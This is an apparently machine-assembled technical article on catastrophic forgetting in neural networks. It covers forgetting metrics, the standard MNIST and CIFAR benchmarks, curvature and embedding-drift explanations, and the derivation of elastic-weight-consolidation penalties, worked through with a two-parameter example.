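# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks and the quadratic penalties that approximate multitask learning

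## Sequential training, multitask training and how forgetting is measured

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a neural network on one task makes it much worse at a task it learned earlier. For example, a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones almost perfectly can become bad at this after training briefly on twos and threes. Researchers first demonstrated the effect in 1989. It is now a central problem in continual learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with models that keep learning as their data change.

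To avoid forgetting, companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together when new data arrive, despite the cost of computing, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi report in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024). Retraining requires the old data, which are often no longer available. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) mention privacy and limited memory as common reasons. The practical question is then how close a network can come to the retrained one when only the new data are available.

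### Two losses, one of them out of reach

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are written together as a list θ. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network does on a set of training examples. For a classifier, the usual loss on one example is −log p_θ(y|x), where p_θ(y|x) is the network's probability for the correct label y given the input x. This loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows large as it approaches 0.

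Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the algorithm takes a small step the other way and repeats:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here the learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, which makes the method stochastic gradient descent.

Now suppose there are two tasks. The source task, or task A, comes first and has the loss L_A. Training on it ends at the parameter values θ*_A, the source solution. The new task, task B, has the loss L_B. Fine-tuning means starting from θ*_A and running gradient descent on new data; it is "plain" fine-tuning when the loss is L_B alone and nothing protects task A. Multitask training uses the data of both tasks together and minimises

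L_A(θ) + L_B(θ)

The problem is to make this sum small when only L_B can still be computed. Without the source data, L_A cannot be evaluated at a new value of θ. Every method in the elastic weight consolidation family therefore relies on θ*_A and on quantities computed from the source data and saved before the data were lost.

A weight λ in front of L_A sets how much the source task counts relative to the new one. λ has the same role in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), which introduced elastic weight consolidation. Task A can also be more than one task. As van de Ven (2025) points out in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, the set-up works recursively, so the source task can be whatever the network has learned so far.

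Sometimes it is sensible to keep the data from earlier tasks and replay it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that this becomes impractical for long sequences, because the amount of data stored and replayed grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

### The discovery

Before 1989, most people expected forgetting to be mild. According to the 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and colleagues had conjectured in 1986 that the many small parameter changes made for a new task would mostly cancel each other out in their effect on old ones. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested this with sums that children learn at school. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) gives the figures from their test.

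The network first trained on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it got them all right. It then trained on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later they were at 1%, and by the fifteenth trial there were none. Accuracy dropped at the start of the second phase even on 1+2 and 2+1, which belong to both sets.

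In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal") and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen put a neural network through a similar procedure, it lost almost all of the first list after an amount of second-list training that left people with about half of it. The researchers changed the number of hidden units, varied the learning rate and froze some of the weights, but none of these changes reduced the forgetting enough. When they trained a network on both lists at once, it learned all the pairs.

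If the same network can learn both tasks from interleaved examples, then some setting of θ works for both, and sequential training fails to reach one. This rules out the simplest explanation for forgetting, that the network is too small.

A year later, Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in models of how people recognise items they have studied. Ratcliff also found that further learning did not steadily improve the models' ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes reduced it.

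French treats catastrophic forgetting as an extreme form of the stability–plasticity problem, which any memory system faces: it must respond to new input without losing what it has already stored. Freezing the network at θ*_A gives perfect stability but prevents learning, while plain fine-tuning gives full plasticity with no protection against forgetting. The penalty weight λ sets where a method falls between these extremes.

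Catastrophic forgetting persisted in larger and more modern networks. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues compared training algorithms and activation functions in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013). They found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave the best trade-off between remembering the old task and adapting to the new one. The ranking of activation functions changed from one pair of tasks to the next.

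### Measuring what is lost

Most measures of forgetting are calculated from a table of accuracies, where a(k, j) is the accuracy on task j's test examples after training on task k ends. The table below gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for a network trained on three tasks in sequence and, for comparison, a multitask network.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90 | 12 | 10 |
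| After training on task 2 | 92 | 95 | 14 |
| After training on task 3 | 60 | 75 | 93 |
| Multitask training on all three | 97 | 96 | 95 |

Average final accuracy is the mean of the last sequential row, (60 + 75 + 93) / 3 = 76%. The multitask network averages 96%, so sequential training lowered average final accuracy by 20 points.

The average hides where those points went. The 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues gives the bluntest case: a network with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with 100% and 0%. The first has forgotten everything and the second has learned nothing new. So papers also report forgetting for each task. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define it as the best accuracy the network ever had on the task, minus the accuracy it has now. After training on the last task, T, the forgetting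 of an earlier task j is

f_j = max a(l, j) − a(T, j), with the maximum over all l < T

In the example, accuracy on task 1 peaked at 92% and ended at 60%, so its forgetting is 32 points. Accuracy on task 2 fell from 95% to 75%, so its forgetting is 20 points. Average forgetting is 26 points. Task 3 has no forgetting value yet because no task was trained after it.

Another convention measures forgetting from the score immediately after the task's own training. Task 1 then starts at 90% and loses 30 points, and average forgetting drops to 25 points. With its sign reversed (−25), this measure is called backward transfer, and *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) uses it. Chaudhry and colleagues object that it misses changes between that first score and the final one, such as the brief improvement in task 1 here from training on task 2. The difference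 is usually small, but numbers from the two conventions are not directly comparable. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) uses both.

Accuracy on the new task, 93% for task 3, also matters because a strong penalty can reduce forgetting to zero by preventing any learning. Chaudhry and colleagues subtract this accuracy from the accuracy that a jointly trained reference network reaches on the same task and call the difference intransigence. In the example it is 95 − 93 = 2 points, so nearly all of the 20-point deficit comes from forgetting.

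Some papers also report forward transfer, which is how much training on earlier tasks raises a network's score on a task it has not yet trained on. If an untrained network scores 10% on every task, the entries 12 and 14 above the diagonal are gains of 2 and 4 points, or 3 on average.

All of these measures count right answers, but a wrong answer does not prove that the network has lost the knowledge. French describes an alternative by Hetherington and Seidenberg, who measured how long a network took to relearn the old material. Networks that seemed to have lost everything often recovered it very quickly. Later work showed that not all catastrophic forgetting can be reversed so quickly, and the accuracy table does not show whether it can be in a given case.

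### The standard tests

Most experiments build their tasks from an existing image collection. The most common is MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels.

In permuted MNIST, each task applies one fixed random reordering of the 784 pixel positions to every image, and the network still has to name the digit. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so each scrambled version is as hard as the original but needs a different solution. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used this test for their first experiments. Researchers can use it to generate any number of equally difficult tasks, but nothing in the world changes in this way, and van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias say in *Three types of incremental learning* (2022) that the field has largely dropped it as too artificial.

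In Rotated MNIST, each task rotates the digits by a fixed angle. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2025), a replication of elastic weight consolidation that reuses the original paper's title, has ten tasks, from 0° to 90° in steps of 10°. Digits look similar at neighbouring angles, so learning one task helps with the next. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a single network on 20 rotations in sequence and measured a forward transfer of 42.5 points. Its final accuracy was 53% and its backward transfer was −9 points. The network had averaged only a little over 60% just after learning each rotation, so most of its final error was present before any forgetting.

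Split MNIST divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each, without changing the images. Split CIFAR does the same with small colour photographs. Split CIFAR-10 usually has five tasks of two classes, and the version of Split CIFAR-100 in the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues has ten tasks of ten classes, with 500 training images per class. In that version, the network's early layers were pretrained on CIFAR-10 and stayed frozen throughout, so forgetting could come only from changes to the later layers.

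### What the network knows at test time

The same sequence of tasks can be easy or nearly impossible, depending on what happens at test time. Van de Ven and Tolias distinguish three settings, and Split MNIST illustrates how they differ in difficulty.

In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task's identity along with the image. If the task is to tell zeros from ones, for example, the network only has to choose between those two digits. Each task can have its own set of output units, called a "head", on top of shared layers.

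In domain-incremental learning, the network is not given the task identity and does not need it, because every task has the same possible answers. In Split MNIST, for example, the task might be to classify each digit as even or odd. Permuted and rotated MNIST fit this setting most naturally, as does learning to drive in different weather.

Quadratic penalties do very badly in class-incremental learning, where the network must work out the task identity as part of its answer, for example by deciding which of the ten digits an image shows. This requires it to distinguish between classes that never appeared in the same training phase. A network that learned cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later, must now tell a cat from a cow.

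Chaudhry and colleagues consider the class-incremental setting more practical, since knowing the task in advance is a substantial hint. If each task contained only one class, knowing the task would reveal the class. But the easier settings do occur, as when someone who plays both piano and violin always knows which one they are playing.

### The floor and the ceiling

A method's score is hard to interpret without knowing what the same network achieves with no protection against forgetting and with all the data. Plain fine-tuning is the floor because it uses no information about the source task beyond the weights it starts from. Multitask training is the ceiling because it minimises the sum of the task losses, which the sequential methods can only approximate. The table gives both as average final accuracy in per cent. The permuted MNIST figures, for ten tasks, come from van de Ven and Tolias,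 and the rest come from the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues.

| Test | Task identity at test time | Plain fine-tuning | Multitask training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | given | 84.32 | 99.67 |
| Split MNIST | not needed | 60.13 | 98.59 |
| Split MNIST | to be inferred | 19.89 | 98.17 |
| Permuted MNIST | given | 81.79 | 97.68 |
| Permuted MNIST | not needed | 78.51 | 97.59 |
| Permuted MNIST | to be inferred | 17.26 | 97.59 |
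| Split CIFAR-100 | given | 61.43 | 78.78 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | not needed | 18.42 | 46.85 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | to be inferred | 7.71 | 49.78 |

On the two MNIST tests, the multitask score hardly changes between settings, while the sequential score drops sharply. The 19.89% on Split MNIST is about what a network would score if it recognised only the last two digits it trained on, since those make up a fifth of the test images. When the task identity is given, guessing alone would score 50%, so 84.32% is less impressive than it looks.

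A method can score above the ceiling or below plain fine-tuning, because neither is a mathematical bound. On Split CIFAR-100 with the task identity given, one replay method scored 79.14% against the ceiling's 78.78%, a difference about the size of the error bars. Learning without forgetting, which trains the network to reproduce the old network's outputs on new images, reached only 69.84% on permuted MNIST with the task identity given, well below plain fine-tuning.

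Plain fine-tuning can also be too easy a baseline to beat. When the network knows which task it faces, one could split the parameter budget into separate small networks, one per task, so that learning one task can't interfere with another. Van de Ven and colleagues tried this in their 2022 comparison and got 99.57% on Split MNIST and 76.83% on Split CIFAR-100. Most of the continual learning methods they tested beat plain fine-tuning comfortably but scored below the separate networks, so they regard the separate networks as the fairer lower target in that setting.

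The floor set by plain fine-tuning also differs slightly between papers. On Split MNIST with the task identity given, it was 87.19% in 2019, 84.32% in 2022 and 85.41% in the 2025 study by van de Ven, although all three used two hidden layers of 400 units and 2,000 training steps per task. A two-point gain over a floor taken from another paper may therefore not reflect a real improvement.

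## Why training on a new task damages an old one

Plain fine-tuning follows the gradient of L_B, which contains no information about L_A. If a change to the weights lowers L_B slightly and ruins performance on task A, gradient descent makes the change anyway. A neural network uses largely the same weights for every input, so a change made for one image also alters the outputs for others. If each task had its own parameters, training on task B would not harm task A, just as rewriting one entry in a lookup table leaves the others unchanged.

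### The cost of moving the weights

Let Δ be the total change in the parameters since the end of source training. For small Δ, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the change in the source loss:

L_A(θ*_A + Δ) − L_A(θ*_A) ≈ g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here g and H are the gradient and Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of L_A at the source solution. The term g·Δ is the effect of the slope, and ½ΔᵀHΔ is the effect of curvature, which is how fast the slope changes along the way.

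Training on the old task stops near a minimum of its loss, L_A, where the gradient g is almost zero. For a weight change Δ, the first-order term g·Δ therefore nearly vanishes, and curvature accounts for most of the damage. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues analyze forgetting this way in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020). Even a short move in a steeply curved direction can raise L_A a lot, whereas the weights can move a long way in a flat direction with almost no increase.

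A network with only two parameters, x and y, shows the difference. Suppose the losses are

L_A = 5x² + 0.05y²

L_B = ½[(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²]

Training on task A ends at (0, 0), where L_A is 0 and L_B is 1. The curvature of L_A is 10 along x and 0.1 along y, so task A is 100 times as sensitive to x. But L_B has the same curvature along both axes. Its gradient at (0, 0) is (−1, −1), and gradient descent moves in a straight line to (1, 1), where L_B is 0 and L_A is 5.05. The move in x causes 5.00 of the increase in L_A, and the equally long move in y causes 0.05.

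The damage to task A grows with the square of the distance moved. The first tenth of the path lowers L_B by 0.19 and raises L_A by 0.05, while the last tenth lowers L_B by 0.01 and raises L_A by 0.96. Direction matters even more. Moving y to 1 while leaving x at 0 would have halved L_B and raised L_A by only 0.05. Plain fine-tuning cannot favour that route because it has no access to the curvature of L_A.

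Mirzadeh and colleagues also give an upper bound on forgetting, ½λ_max‖Δ‖², where λ_max is the curvature of L_A in its most curved direction. In the example, the bound is 10, about twice the true damage. They point out that the bound is usually much looser in a large network. With millions of dimensions, a move is likely to be almost perpendicular to any one direction, including the most curved, so the curvature in the other directions matters too.

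Forgetting also has a first-order explanation. A small step on the new data changes the loss ℓ on an old example by about −η∇L_B·∇ℓ, so the loss rises if the two gradients point in opposing directions. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tests this by training language models on questions they had answered wrongly and retesting them on questions they had answered correctly. Among old questions whose gradients opposed those of the new ones, forgetting was concentrated in the one-third with the strongest opposition.

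The two explanations are compatible. The source gradient g is an average over examples, and it can be zero while the individual gradients are not, so the first step harms some old examples and helps others. The average also stops being zero once the weights move. At (0.1, 0.1) in the example, the gradient of L_A is (1, 0.01), so further steps towards (1, 1) increase L_A.

### How well curvature predicts forgetting

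If the second-order account is right, a network that ends source training in a flatter region should forget less. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared training on permuted MNIST with and without techniques that favour flat minima, such as dropout, small batches and a high learning rate that decays over time. Using these techniques for the source task alone reduced forgetting by 75%, for the new task alone by 36%, and for both by 92%. These results do not isolate the effect of curvature, however, because the techniques also keep the weights small, which tends to shorten the distance between one solution and the next.

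Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, separate the effect of curvature from that of distance moved in language models. They pretrained some models with sharpness-aware minimisation, which steers training towards flat regions by taking each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. They then fine-tuned one of these models, with 60 million parameters, on computer code. Its loss on the pretraining data rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary model that had learned the code equally well. The curvature along the fine-tuning path was lower for the flatter model, and Watts and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to this rather than to the weights moving a shorter distance.

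Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits changes its parameters without any new task, and this can also lower its benchmark performance. On a model with a billion parameters, a late phase of sharpness-aware training reduced that loss of performance by 40%. It also reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%, but did not help after fine-tuning on a music dataset.

The quadratic formula is less reliable for predicting how much the loss will rise. Watts and colleagues computed ½ΔᵀHΔ for the actual weight changes in the 60-million-parameter models and compared it with the measured rise in loss. The formula usually overestimated the rise. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates and less accurate at higher rates and after longer pretraining.

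In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) built a first-order model of how small parameter changes affect a language model's preference for the right answer to each of a set of questions. On small test changes, its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.974 or better. They also used it to make five forecasts of forgetting, which they registered in advance, and all five failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, forgetting a single fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than the largest one they had checked.

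Adding curvature would not necessarily fix this. Su and Zhang prove that two systems can have the same derivatives near the starting point, up to any chosen order, and still differ in how likely they are to forget once the weights leave that region. Measurements at θ*_A therefore help predict forgetting only if fine-tuning stays close enough to θ*_A for the local approximation to hold.

*Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) objects to explaining forgetting by the curvature of the source loss, because how much a network forgets of the same source task varies greatly with the task that follows. In its experiments, the gradient at the first step on the new task correlated strongly with later forgetting. This is a good objection to using only λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the source loss's Hessian H, but not to using ΔᵀHΔ, which depends on the new task through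 the weight change Δ.

### Why gradient descent misses a shared solution

No setting of x and y in the example makes both losses zero, but large networks usually have more freedom to fit both tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that many settings of θ give the same performance on a task, so a network with more parameters than the task needs (an overparameterised network) is likely to have a solution to task B close to θ*_A.

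A small change to the example shows how gradient descent can miss a solution to both tasks. Let L_A = 5x² and L_B = ½(x + y − 1)². Every point with x = 0 solves task A, every point with x + y = 1 solves task B, and (0, 1) solves both. Gradient descent on L_B starts at (0, 0), moves x and y equally, and stops at (0.5, 0.5), where L_B is zero but L_A has risen from 0 to 1.25. It has found the solution to task B closest to its starting point in ordinary distance, which does not depend on L_A.

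The same thing happens in overparameterised linear models of any size. Training on each task projects the current parameters onto the set of solutions to that task, as *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) describes.

Alternating between the tasks reduces forgetting. From (0.5, 0.5), more training on task A leads to (0, 0.5), and a second round on task B ends at (0.25, 0.75), where L_A is 0.31, down from 1.25 after the first round. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and Ward (2022) prove that when a fixed set of tasks repeats in a cycle, forgetting shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the number of cycles. The parameters can still approach the joint solution arbitrarily slowly. If the two lines of solutions are almost parallel, moving between them causes little forgetting, but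 the point where they cross may be far away. In the usual continual learning problem, the network does not train on the source task again.

Some evidence suggests that real networks also have a good joint solution that is easy to reach from the source solution. *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020) reports experiments on rotated MNIST and CIFAR in which multitask training started from the source solution. The loss stayed low along the entire straight line between the source and multitask solutions. Plain fine-tuning could have followed that line without crossing a region of high loss, but it reached a different solution.

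The learning rate affects where training ends in real networks, whereas in the linear model it has no effect as long as training converges. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four language models of about a billion parameters each on conversational data. Among models that reached the same loss on these data, those trained at higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability. This is probably because the change in a model's internal representations grows in proportion to step length, while the improvement in the loss grows more slowly, so larger steps cause more change for the same amount of learning. The same network can fit the new data equally well and forget less, which is evidence that limited capacity is not the only cause of forgetting in these models.

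The evidence is mixed on whether extra parameters reduce forgetting. They do in the linear model of the 2022 analysis. But *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) found that widening three kinds of image network until they had roughly ten times as many parameters hardly changed the percentage of accuracy lost on the source task. The tasks may explain the difference. The linear analysis relates its two tasks by a random rotation, and random directions overlap less as the number of dimensions grows, whereas widening a network does not make two sets of photographs less alike.

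### Which layers and which tasks

Ramasesh and colleagues also looked for where in the network forgetting occurs. They divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five. In one split, the first task contained airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and the second contained dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, three standard designs for image recognition, on one task and then the other, typically for 30 passes through each task's training data. Each task had its own head.

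The layers near the input produced almost the same activations before and after training on the new task, while those near the output changed a lot. To find out whether these changes caused the forgetting, the researchers reset some of the layers to their values from the end of source training. Resetting the layers nearest the output raised accuracy on the source task much more than resetting those nearest the input. Freezing the lowest layers during training on the new task had little effect on how well the network learned it.

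Much of the information about the source task was still in the network. After the network had forgotten the task, Ramasesh and colleagues trained a new linear classifier to recognise the source classes from the network's internal activations. As a control, they did the same with an untrained network. The table shows percentage accuracy on the source task.

| | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
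| Before training on the new task | 86.9 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| After training on the new task | 47.5 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| New classifier on the activations after forgetting | 80.2 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| New classifier on an untrained network's activations | 44.7 | 42.0 | 54.3 |

For ResNet and VGG, the new classifier came within about a percentage point of the original accuracy. It needs labelled source data, so it is useful only as a diagnostic. It relied more on earlier layers after forgetting than before, which fits the other evidence that forgetting damages the later layers most.

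Part of the damage comes from the new task's head, which starts with random weights. All three networks forgot less when Ramasesh and colleagues trained this head alone for a few passes before training the rest of the network. Accuracy on the new task hardly fell.

Forgetting can also occur far from the output. Photographs of cats and ships share edges and textures, so the early layers can serve both, but in permuted MNIST only the inputs change between tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that, for very different permutations, networks trained with elastic weight consolidation shared the layers near the output and used more separate weights in the early layers.

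The similarity of the tasks also matters, but it initially seemed to reduce forgetting in one case and increase it in another. A network trained to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when the new task was another pair of objects than when it was a pair of animals. But when the first task included two animals and two objects, training on new objects harmed the old object classes more than the animal classes.

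Ramasesh and colleagues explain this with a simplified network in which only the last layer changes. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed features g_μ(x). A step on a new example x′ then changes the output for an old example x in proportion to the overlap of their features:

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_μ g_μ(x) g_μ(x′)

If the overlap is zero, the old outputs stay the same however far the weights move, because in the Taylor expansion all the movement is in directions where L_A is flat. If the two tasks are identical, the overlap is large, but the new training reinforces the same answers and does no harm. Forgetting is worst between these extremes, when the network represents the new examples much like the old ones but has to produce different outputs.

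This explanation resolves the contradiction. Training only on objects doesn't push a network to represent animals differently, so learning animals later interferes with what it learned about objects, while a network trained on both already represents them separately. Two further experiments support it. When the researchers made the new task by blending source and new images in varying proportions, forgetting peaked at intermediate blends. When they added a class of miscellaneous "other" images to the source task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, the network forgot less.

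### Output embeddings in language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its last layer holds a list of numbers w_t for each token t, called the output embedding. The model multiplies w_t by a vector h that summarises the preceding text, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities p_t. The gradient of the loss for one output embedding is

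∂L/∂w_t = (p_t − 1[t = y])h

where y is the correct next token and 1[t = y] is 1 if t is that token and 0 otherwise. If a token never occurs in the new data, its gradient is always p_t h, and every step lowers its score.

These gradients are tiny because p_t is tiny, but they can still do significant damage. Most language models train with Adam or a close variant, which divides each parameter's average gradient by a running measure of the gradient's size. Small gradients that keep pointing the same way therefore produce steps of nearly full size. After enough steps on Korean text, for instance, the model gives English words scores that are too low.

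In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) tested how much forgetting this causes. They trained language models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured the rise in loss on English and code. In five models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, they froze the output embedding values with the smallest gradients. Most of these values belong to tokens that are rare in the new data. Freezing them removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting and did not reduce learning of Korean. Freezing input embedding values with equally small gradients changed forgetting by less than 2%.

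They then tried a gentler remedy on eight models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Adam adds a small constant, ε, to the denominator of each update, and a larger ε shrinks the steps of parameters with tiny gradients. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ in only the output layer removed 39.4% to 67.9% of forgetting in the seven models that trained stably. The 160-million-parameter model was unstable at the learning rate that the selection procedure picked, but at a lower rate the change removed 73% of its forgetting. In two of six runs at 410 million parameters, the change reduced forgetting only a little and the model learned less Korean.

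These models also forget in the body, the part between the input and output embeddings. Freezing weights with larger gradients there removed between a quarter and over half of the forgetting, but it also reduced learning of Korean, by as much as 41% in one model. The output embeddings of rare tokens are unusual because protecting them doesn't reduce that learning.

How much of the forgetting comes from the output embeddings depends on the data. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned on English instructions, which contain few unfamiliar tokens, freezing the output embeddings removed less than 3% of forgetting in the two models with separate input and output embeddings. Freezing the feedforward layers in the body removed 28% in one and 40% in the other. Forgetting rose with the share of tokens in the old text that were rare in the new data. This share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63%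 for Korean, and the loss of the 410-million-parameter model rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. The comparison exaggerates the effect of Korean because the Korean runs used a higher learning rate, which alone raised forgetting roughly fourfold.

This mechanism cannot explain all forgetting, because it requires an optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient. Ramasesh and colleagues found forgetting in image networks trained using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which does no such rescaling. In the second-order account, the choice of optimiser affects the parameter change Δ, and Adam makes Δ large for parameters that barely affect the loss on the new data but strongly affect the loss on the old data.

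### Erased or only hidden

Much of what a network seems to forget appears to survive, judging by the classifiers of Ramasesh and colleagues and by how quickly early networks relearned old material. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a network recovered some lost facts without seeing the old data again. A small language model was trained on facts about invented people and then on facts about new people. The new facts used only half of the possible answers, such as half of the cities. The model soon stopped recalling old facts whose answers lay in the other half. As training on the new facts continued, its recall of those old facts partly recovered, then slowly declined again.

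Early in fine-tuning, all the new examples favour the same half of the answers. This shifts the model's internal states for all facts in the same direction, which hides old answers from the other half but preserves the differences between individual facts. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with predicting them, so training partly reverses it. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the model's output scores, they removed the sudden collapse but not the slow decline.

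A similar pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. Recall of old facts recovered during fine-tuning on invented people with randomly assigned details, but not on real products and their manufacturers. A product's type gives a clue to its maker, so the common shift stays useful and training does not reverse it. In both cases, removing the largest direction of change from each weight matrix in the body of the model restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

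Editing the weights after training does not always reverse forgetting, however. Han and colleagues tried to undo the drift in the output embeddings after training on Korean, but this reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. Other changes in the same embeddings had already compensated for the drift, so removing it left those changes with nothing to offset. In that setting, forgetting had to be prevented during training.

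## A quadratic stand-in for the missing source loss

The second-order expansion that explains forgetting can also stand in for the source loss L_A during training on task B. It needs only the source solution θ*_A and the derivatives of L_A at that point.

### From the Taylor expansion to a penalty

For any θ near the source solution, the expansion is

L_A(θ) ≈ L_A(θ*_A) + g·(θ − θ*_A) + ½(θ − θ*_A)ᵀH(θ − θ*_A)

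The constant L_A(θ*_A) shifts the whole loss surface up or down without moving its lowest point, so training can ignore it. The gradient g is zero if θ*_A is a minimum of L_A, and the middle term then disappears. Adding the remaining term to the new loss gives

L_B(θ) + (λ/2)(θ − θ*_A)ᵀH(θ − θ*_A)

With λ = 1, this approximates the multitask loss L_A + L_B up to a constant. The added term is a quadratic penalty on the distance from θ*_A, called the anchor. Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) derive the penalty this way in *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* and show that elastic weight consolidation and several related methods fit the same formula, differing mainly in the matrix they use for H.

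The gradient of the new objective is ∇L_B(θ) + λH(θ − θ*_A). *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick et al.) compares the penalty to a spring that ties each parameter to its old value, with stiffer springs for the parameters that matter most to task A. Training starts at θ*_A, where the penalty's gradient is zero, so the first step is the same as in plain fine-tuning. The penalty's gradient then grows in proportion to the distance moved, and training settles where it cancels the gradient of the task B loss.

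The natural value of λ depends on whether L_A and L_B are sums or averages over training examples. If they are sums, λ = 1 gives every example the same weight. If they are averages, the equivalent value is N_A/N_B, the number of source examples divided by the number of new ones.

Training rarely stops exactly at a minimum. If it stops early, g is not zero, and dropping the middle term means treating the stopping point as the minimum. The penalty then holds the parameters near a point that further training on task A would have moved them away from. *Local vs Global continual learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) therefore keeps the gradient term in its general objective, which requires storing only one extra number per parameter.

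Stopping source training early can also make the penalty negative. At a minimum of the source loss, H has no negative eigenvalues, so the penalty is never below zero. Before training reaches a minimum, H may have some, and the penalty would then fall as the weights moved away from the source solution in the corresponding directions.

Even when the approximation is centered on a true minimum, every change to the weights either raises the estimated source loss or leaves it unchanged, so the penalty cannot represent a new task that improves performance on the old one.

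### The two-parameter example with a penalty

In the earlier example, the losses were L_A = 5x² + 0.05y² and L_B = ½[(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²]. The anchor is (0, 0), where training on task A ended. The Hessian of L_A is diag(10, 0.1), a matrix with these two values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With λ = 1, the penalised loss is

½[(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²] + ½(10x² + 0.1y²)

Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives (x − 1) + 10x = 0, so x = 1/11, or about 0.091. The same calculation for y gives 1/1.1, or about 0.909. This point is exactly the multitask minimum, because the penalty here is L_A itself.

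A uniform penalty, (c/2)(x² + y²), replaces the Hessian with the same curvature c for both parameters. L_B also weights both parameters equally, so for every c the minimum of L_B plus the penalty lies on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), at x = y = 1/(1 + c). The total loss along this line is lowest at c = 5.05, the mean of the two curvatures.

| Method | x | y | L_A | L_B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
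| No training on task B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 5.05 | 0 | 5.05 |
| Best uniform penalty (c = 5.05) | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.138 | 0.697 | 0.835 |
| True Hessian, λ = 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 1.299 | 0.125 | 1.424 |
| True Hessian, λ = 1 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.500 |
| True Hessian, λ = 10 | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.013 | 0.615 | 0.628 |
| Multitask training | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.500 |

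The uniform penalty restricts y even though moving y hardly affects task A, and it still lets x move almost twice as far as it should. Stopping plain fine-tuning partway also can't do better than 0.835, because its path runs along the same line. The Hessian penalty does better only with a suitable λ. At λ = 0.1, it does worse than the best uniform penalty and worse than not training on task B at all.

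The example also shows how much omitting the gradient term can raise the loss. Suppose training on task A had stopped at (0.1, 0.1), where the gradient is (1, 0.01). With the gradient term included, the penalised minimum would still be (0.091, 0.909). Without it, the minimum moves to (0.182, 0.918) and the total loss rises from 0.50 to 0.55. Nearly all of the increase comes from x, which had more task A loss left to remove when training stopped.

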